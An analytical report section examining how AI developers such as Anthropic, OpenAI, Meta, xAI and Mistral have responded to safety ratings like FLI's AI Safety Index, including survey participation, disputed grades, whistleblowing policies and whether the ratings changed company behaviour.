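xAI's coding is the most surprising. xAI issued a new framework on 30 December 2025, but FLI still gave its reviewers the August version more than five months later. Stelling and colleagues also discuss only the February and August versions in their March 2026 revision. The finding that xAI names no decision-maker is well supported for August 2025. It may or may not hold for the December framework, and FLI's F for xAI overall doesn't settle it.

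Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, two versions after the one FLI coded. The policy has a section on external review, so FLI's entry on audits is the most likely to need changes, but the rules on the board and the trust are also worth checking. SaferAI's paper and METR's comparison are further out of date because they use version 2.2.

FLI's entries for Google DeepMind and Meta supersede those in SaferAI's paper and METR's edition. The change matters more for Meta, which now names the people who approve its models, than for Google, which has kept its vague wording. SaferAI's online ratings, updated in July 2026, may already reflect both new frameworks.

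OpenAI's entry looks the most stable, since all three organisations coded the same version of its framework. But that version predates the October 2025 restructuring, and the Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. FLI records this in its governance sheet, but not in its entry on who oversees releases.

FLI had also stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so none of the codings in the table reflect that incident or any change OpenAI made in response.

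## How developers have responded to being rated

Companies could clear up many of these uncertainties by answering the raters' questions. Some do, while others dispute their grades, change a policy or ignore the rater, and OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics.

### Answering the survey

The best record of cooperation is the survey that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sends to every company it grades. For July 2025, the table uses the list of responses published by FLI (2025).

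| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios that more than half the companies now take part, after almost no interest at first. That is correct, but the growth came in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined. Since then Meta has started taking part and xAI has stopped, so the total has stayed at five. FLI's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five companies had taken part "for the first time". Three of them had already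 done so in July, so Cumming may have meant that FLI had never had as many as five.

FLI gives companies a small direct reward for answering its survey, since survey engagement is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, survey engagement would make up 1/60 of the overall score, and raising it from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points. Meta's score rose by 0.22 between December and July, and xAI's fell by 0.52, so the survey indicator alone can't explain either change.

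The indirect reward can be larger because the answers also serve as evidence on other indicators. Google's governance grade rose from a D in July 2025 to a C- in December, when it first described its whistleblowing policy to FLI. But FLI had also moved its lobbying indicator from the governance domain to Information Sharing, which probably helped Google's governance grade because the reviewers disliked its lobbying. Google's Information Sharing grade fell from B to C over the same period.

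A developer can answer the surveys and still get a low grade. Z.ai has answered all three in the table and has never scored above 1.12. In the latest survey, it skipped the questions on whistleblowing and said it had not commissioned any independent safety tests before releasing its model.

A candid answer can count against a company. OpenAI told FLI that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It was also the only company to explain how outside testing relates to internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. The advice is good, but FLI did not give it to the companies that had not explained their practice. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that leaving such questions blank is safer.

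FLI could reduce this problem by scoring a missing answer no higher than a bad one. Setting an expiry date for answers would also help. In 2026, FLI based its score for xAI's whistleblowing policy partly on xAI's answers to the previous survey, so xAI kept some credit for information it had declined to update.

### Contesting a score before publication

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a research centre at Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their models and lets them contest their scores before publication. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own transparency reports for the latest edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The Stanford team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

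Seven companies appeared in both this index and FLI's in December 2025. OpenAI and Google cooperated with both raters, while Alibaba and DeepSeek cooperated with neither. Anthropic and xAI answered FLI but did not submit a report to Stanford, and Meta submitted a report to Stanford but did not answer FLI. A company that ignores one rater may therefore cooperate with another, so a single survey is a poor measure of how open a company is.

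Companies know their own documents better than outsiders do, so letting them check a score should catch some mistakes. Such a check could have improved FLI's whistleblowing scores, since Google and Anthropic would both have had an obvious reason to point out the apparent mistakes in theirs.

Companies that contest their scores have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose a rater checks 100 yes/no items, wrongly denies a company five points and wrongly awards it another five. These errors cancel out, but if the company then contests only the five points it was denied, its score ends up five points too high. Companies that don't take part get no such help, so this process can make participants' scores better documented but the ranking less fair. Raters can limit this by rechecking a random sample of uncontested points.

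### Disputing the result

Mistral came last in the July 2026 edition of FLI's Index, the first edition to include it. It told Axios that its models are open weight, so the businesses using them "decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV, adds that Mistral considers the framework unsuited to its approach.

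Mistral's argument is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. The three Chinese developers, which also release open models, finished in the lower half too.

But openness explains only a small part of Mistral's result. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for Current Harms, the domain with that indicator, while Mistral got an F. A C- there would have raised Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to at most about 0.66, still an F. Its other failing grades had much to do with not publishing documents that an open developer can release as easily as a closed one. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but has not done so. It says on its website that it has a formal whistleblowing policy, but FLI found no public copy.

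Mistral could also have explained its approach in the survey. Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" without a response. Mistral may have had good reasons not to trust a campaigning organisation with its answers, but not responding makes its complaint about the result less persuasive.

Press reports can also get the ranking wrong. NDTV swaps two companies, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, although the same article correctly places DeepSeek just behind xAI. A company whose rank is misreported has a legitimate complaint against the reporter rather than the scorecard.

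Google DeepMind made a stronger objection in July 2025, when it said SaferAI's ratings left out some of the company's safety work. SaferAI's researchers largely accept this. Readers who agree with Google can give more weight to the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which count research and testing and place the company third.

The disagreement over open models goes back to the first ratings. In October 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices recommended by the British government, in a review published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people independently scored or checked each item. A company got two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it, for a maximum of 84.

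| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse. The government's document noted that developers of open models usually have less control over what users do with them, though it also said that open access to low-risk models could bring more public scrutiny. A developer that chooses to publish its weights will fail many of these items as a result. The scoring did not account for how much damage a model could do, which seems too harsh for a model that can do little but reasonable for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

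The reviewers published their spreadsheet so that anyone who disagreed could enter different scores and see the effect. This is a better way to dispute a rating than making a statement to a journalist, because critics have to identify the items they would change.

### Did the ratings change anything?

The 2023 review is an early example of how hard it is to tell whether a rating changed what a developer did. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues said that publishing a policy on how to manage more capable models should be a particular priority, since only Anthropic had one. They also noted that OpenAI had already announced a team to write such a policy and that Google DeepMind was already preparing its own. OpenAI published its framework less than two months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The review can't have given them the idea, though it may have led them to publish sooner.

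OpenAI's publication of its whistleblowing policy is a similar case. In July 2025, FLI said that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and that it did so only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement agreements. An early copy that FLI links to is dated October 2024 in its file name, which would place it before FLI's first Index. AI Lab Watch had been giving points for whistleblowing policies since April 2024, so a rating might have contributed. But OpenAI faced far more pressure from press coverage that May and a June open letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for a "right to warn" the public, than from AI Lab Watch, which was one researcher's website.

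Anthropic is a better candidate for a developer that acted on FLI's advice. In July 2025, FLI advised it to publish its full policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". By the December edition, Anthropic had answered the survey for the first time since at least July and promised to release a public version. FLI's 2026 grading sheet cites a published version dated March 2026. This order of events is consistent with FLI's advice having influenced Anthropic.

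During those months, however, Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Anthropic had also signed the EU's code of practice, which lists publishing a whistleblowing policy on a company's website as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

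The California provisions that FLI quotes require a reporting channel, but not publication of the policy. The EU code mentions publication, but only as an example. Google, Mistral and xAI also signed the code's safety chapter, but FLI found no public policy from any of them. So neither the law nor the code was enough by itself to make companies publish.

FLI made the same request to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in July 2025, but a year later none of the three had published a full policy. One success in four requests is weak evidence of FLI's influence, especially since the one company that published, Anthropic, already wanted a reputation for safety. FLI's request may have persuaded Anthropic to publish a policy that it had to write anyway, which would be a real but modest effect.

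The ratings have most clearly affected disclosure. In their answers to FLI's questionnaire, Google and Meta described parts of their whistleblowing systems that they have not published elsewhere. Neither California nor the EU requires companies to fill in the questionnaire, and FLI publishes the answers, so the public knows more about these two companies because they were rated. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress. He was right about the openness, but a survey answer doesn't show that Google treats whistleblowers any better than before.

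### Advice that companies ignored or moved away from

FLI made company-specific recommendations in its July and December 2025 editions. The table compares a selection of them with evidence in the July 2026 edition of what the companies have done since.

| Company | FLI's advice in 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey (December) | Answered |
| Meta | Sign the EU code of practice (December) | Declined |
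| Google DeepMind | Publish the whistleblowing policy (July) | Described in the survey, but not public |
| Z.ai | Publish the framework promised in Seoul (July) | Not published |
| xAI | Assign responsibilities in the framework (December) | None found in the August 2025 version |
| OpenAI | Lobby less against state AI safety laws (December) | Reviewers still found its stance hostile at times |
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones (December) | FLI repeated the advice |

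Meta followed the advice in the table that required the least effort. It also replaced its framework and named two people who can approve a model, after FLI had asked for clearer decision-making authority. FLI's reviewers noticed a change of attitude at Meta after a leadership reshuffle, and the new executives might have made these changes without the Index. SB 53, which sets rules for published frameworks, may also have prompted them.

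xAI's entry needs the usual caution, since FLI did not code the framework that xAI issued at the end of December 2025. For the other companies, the evidence in the table is fairly discouraging. Most of the changes FLI wanted had not happened seven to twelve months later, including some that would have cost very little.

Companies also dropped practices for which FLI had praised them. In July 2025, FLI credited Anthropic as the only company to run human uplift trials for biological risks. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and are among the most direct ways to measure whether a model is dangerous. By December, FLI was criticising Anthropic for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of tests. In July 2026, FLI found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship models it examined.

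FLI had also praised Anthropic in July 2025 for not training its models on users' data. In December it recorded that the company had begun training on users' interactions by default. If good grades had much influence on Anthropic, the company should have kept these practices, because FLI had specifically given it credit for them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause, even though raters had treated such promises as a strength. The companies may have had good reasons, and Anthropic gave a serious one, but the risk of a lower grade was evidently not a big obstacle.

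The grades respond only weakly to what a company does, which probably doesn't help. Anthropic's governance grade fell from an A- in July 2025, before it published its whistleblowing policy, to a B in July 2026, after it had done so. By then the domain no longer included the lobbying indicator, the panel had changed, and FLI had more evidence. A manager at Anthropic would still have struggled to use the grades to show colleagues that publishing the policy was worthwhile.

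xAI's publication of its system prompts shows what can move a company faster. These are the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions led it to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the instructions and promising to keep them up to date. FLI has an indicator for exactly this practice, but the scandals are a sufficient explanation. The pressure also seems to have worn off, because in June 2026 FLI found that xAI had last updated the collection in December.

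### What would show that a rating mattered?

Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He runs the organisation that produces the Index and didn't name a decision that the survey had changed, though he may well have heard about its impact from people at the companies.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. An email in which an executive proposes a new policy because FLI gave the company a D would nearly settle the matter, and lawsuits occasionally make such emails public. Testimony from someone who took part in the decision would also help, especially if they had left the company and had nothing to gain from flattering the raters.

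FLI gives different advice to different companies, so researchers without access to the companies could check whether each one adopts the practices FLI recommended to it more often than equally easy practices that FLI recommended only to others. They would have to exclude practices that a new law or the EU code already required. With nine companies the result would be rough, but a consistent difference over several editions would be hard to attribute to chance or regulation.

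An even better test would use a recommendation that nobody else was making. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is a poor test because journalists, employees and regulators all wanted something similar. A commitment to acknowledge whistleblowers' reports within seven days looks like a better test in the United States, since the California provisions quoted by FLI don't include it. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has not made this commitment. If Anthropic added it to the next version of its policy and cited FLI in the change log, the case that FLI had influenced it would be fairly good.

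### Silence and subpoenas

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not answered any of the surveys in the table above. They lose little by not responding, because few of their customers would choose a model based on FLI's grades and they are accountable first to Chinese regulators. FLI can still grade what they publish, but public grading offers almost no leverage over companies like these. Z.ai is also based in China and has been willing to answer, which suggests that location does not fully explain why the other two have not.

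OpenAI ignored some critics and took legal steps against others. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to The Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. It also subpoenaed Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of FLI's reviewers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said publicly that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked whom his organisation had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

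OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was paying for a campaign against it, and The OpenAI Files had denied his involvement without naming its funders. Demanding a list of everyone a watchdog has talked to is harder to justify. Former employees are among the best sources on how a company makes decisions, and they will be less willing to talk if their names might end up with OpenAI's lawyers. Small organisations also have to pay for legal advice before they can answer or contest such demands.

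These subpoenas concerned the restructuring, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI punishes people for grading it. OpenAI also answered FLI's survey in both 2025 editions. It seems to have treated a questionnaire it could answer on its own terms differently from a campaign that threatened its corporate plans. Raters who use only published frameworks are unlikely to be subpoenaed, but they probably won't learn what former employees know.

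### Writing to fit the criteria

If companies care about their scores, they may find it easier to improve their documents than their conduct. In July 2025, FLI presented its advice as ways to "improve future scores with relatively modest effort". Easy improvements are a sensible place to start, but a company that only wants a better grade may not go beyond them.

The 2023 policies are an early case of companies writing policies to match an outside list of recommendations, which came from the British government. Anthropic lost points on data controls because, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, it seemed to think the government meant only data from users, when it also meant the material used to train models. Its score therefore depended partly on how well it had understood the request. Vague criteria are the easiest to satisfy through careful wording. The reviewers found that all six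 companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", and suggested that it was too vague to be useful.

G42 is the closest thing to a documented case since then. SaferAI helped write the company's framework and later ranked it third of twelve. The advice may have improved G42's practices as well as the framework's text, but readers can't tell from the score whether it did both.

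xAI's vague promise about risk owners also reads like an answer to a checklist, since it borrows the language of SaferAI's criterion and little else. The term is common in risk management, however, so xAI could have picked it up without ever looking at SaferAI's criteria.

There is better evidence that companies often don't tailor their policies to the scorecards. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, for example, lacks two commitments that a company writing for FLI would be unlikely to omit. The policy scored 0 out of 10 for giving employees feedback within three months, although SB 53 already requires Anthropic to provide monthly updates on the reports that the law covers. Writing that duty into the policy and extending it to all reports could have raised its total by up to 0.4 points out of 10. A commitment to acknowledge reports within seven days would have added another 0.4.

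Most companies also scored zero on keeping records securely and deleting them after a fixed period, though they could promise this in a single paragraph. Anthropic's new scaling policy moved away from the fixed thresholds and commitments to pause that SaferAI rewards. At present, the raters have more reason to worry that companies give them too little attention than that companies copy their criteria.

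That could change if regulators or large customers started to use the scores. FLI already describes evidence that would be harder to produce for show. To reach its highest level of transparency on whistleblowing, a company must disclose the number of reports, their subjects, what it did about them and whether employees trust the system. According to FLI, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. A company could still choose flattering figures, but it would need a working system to collect them, and an auditor could check them against its records.
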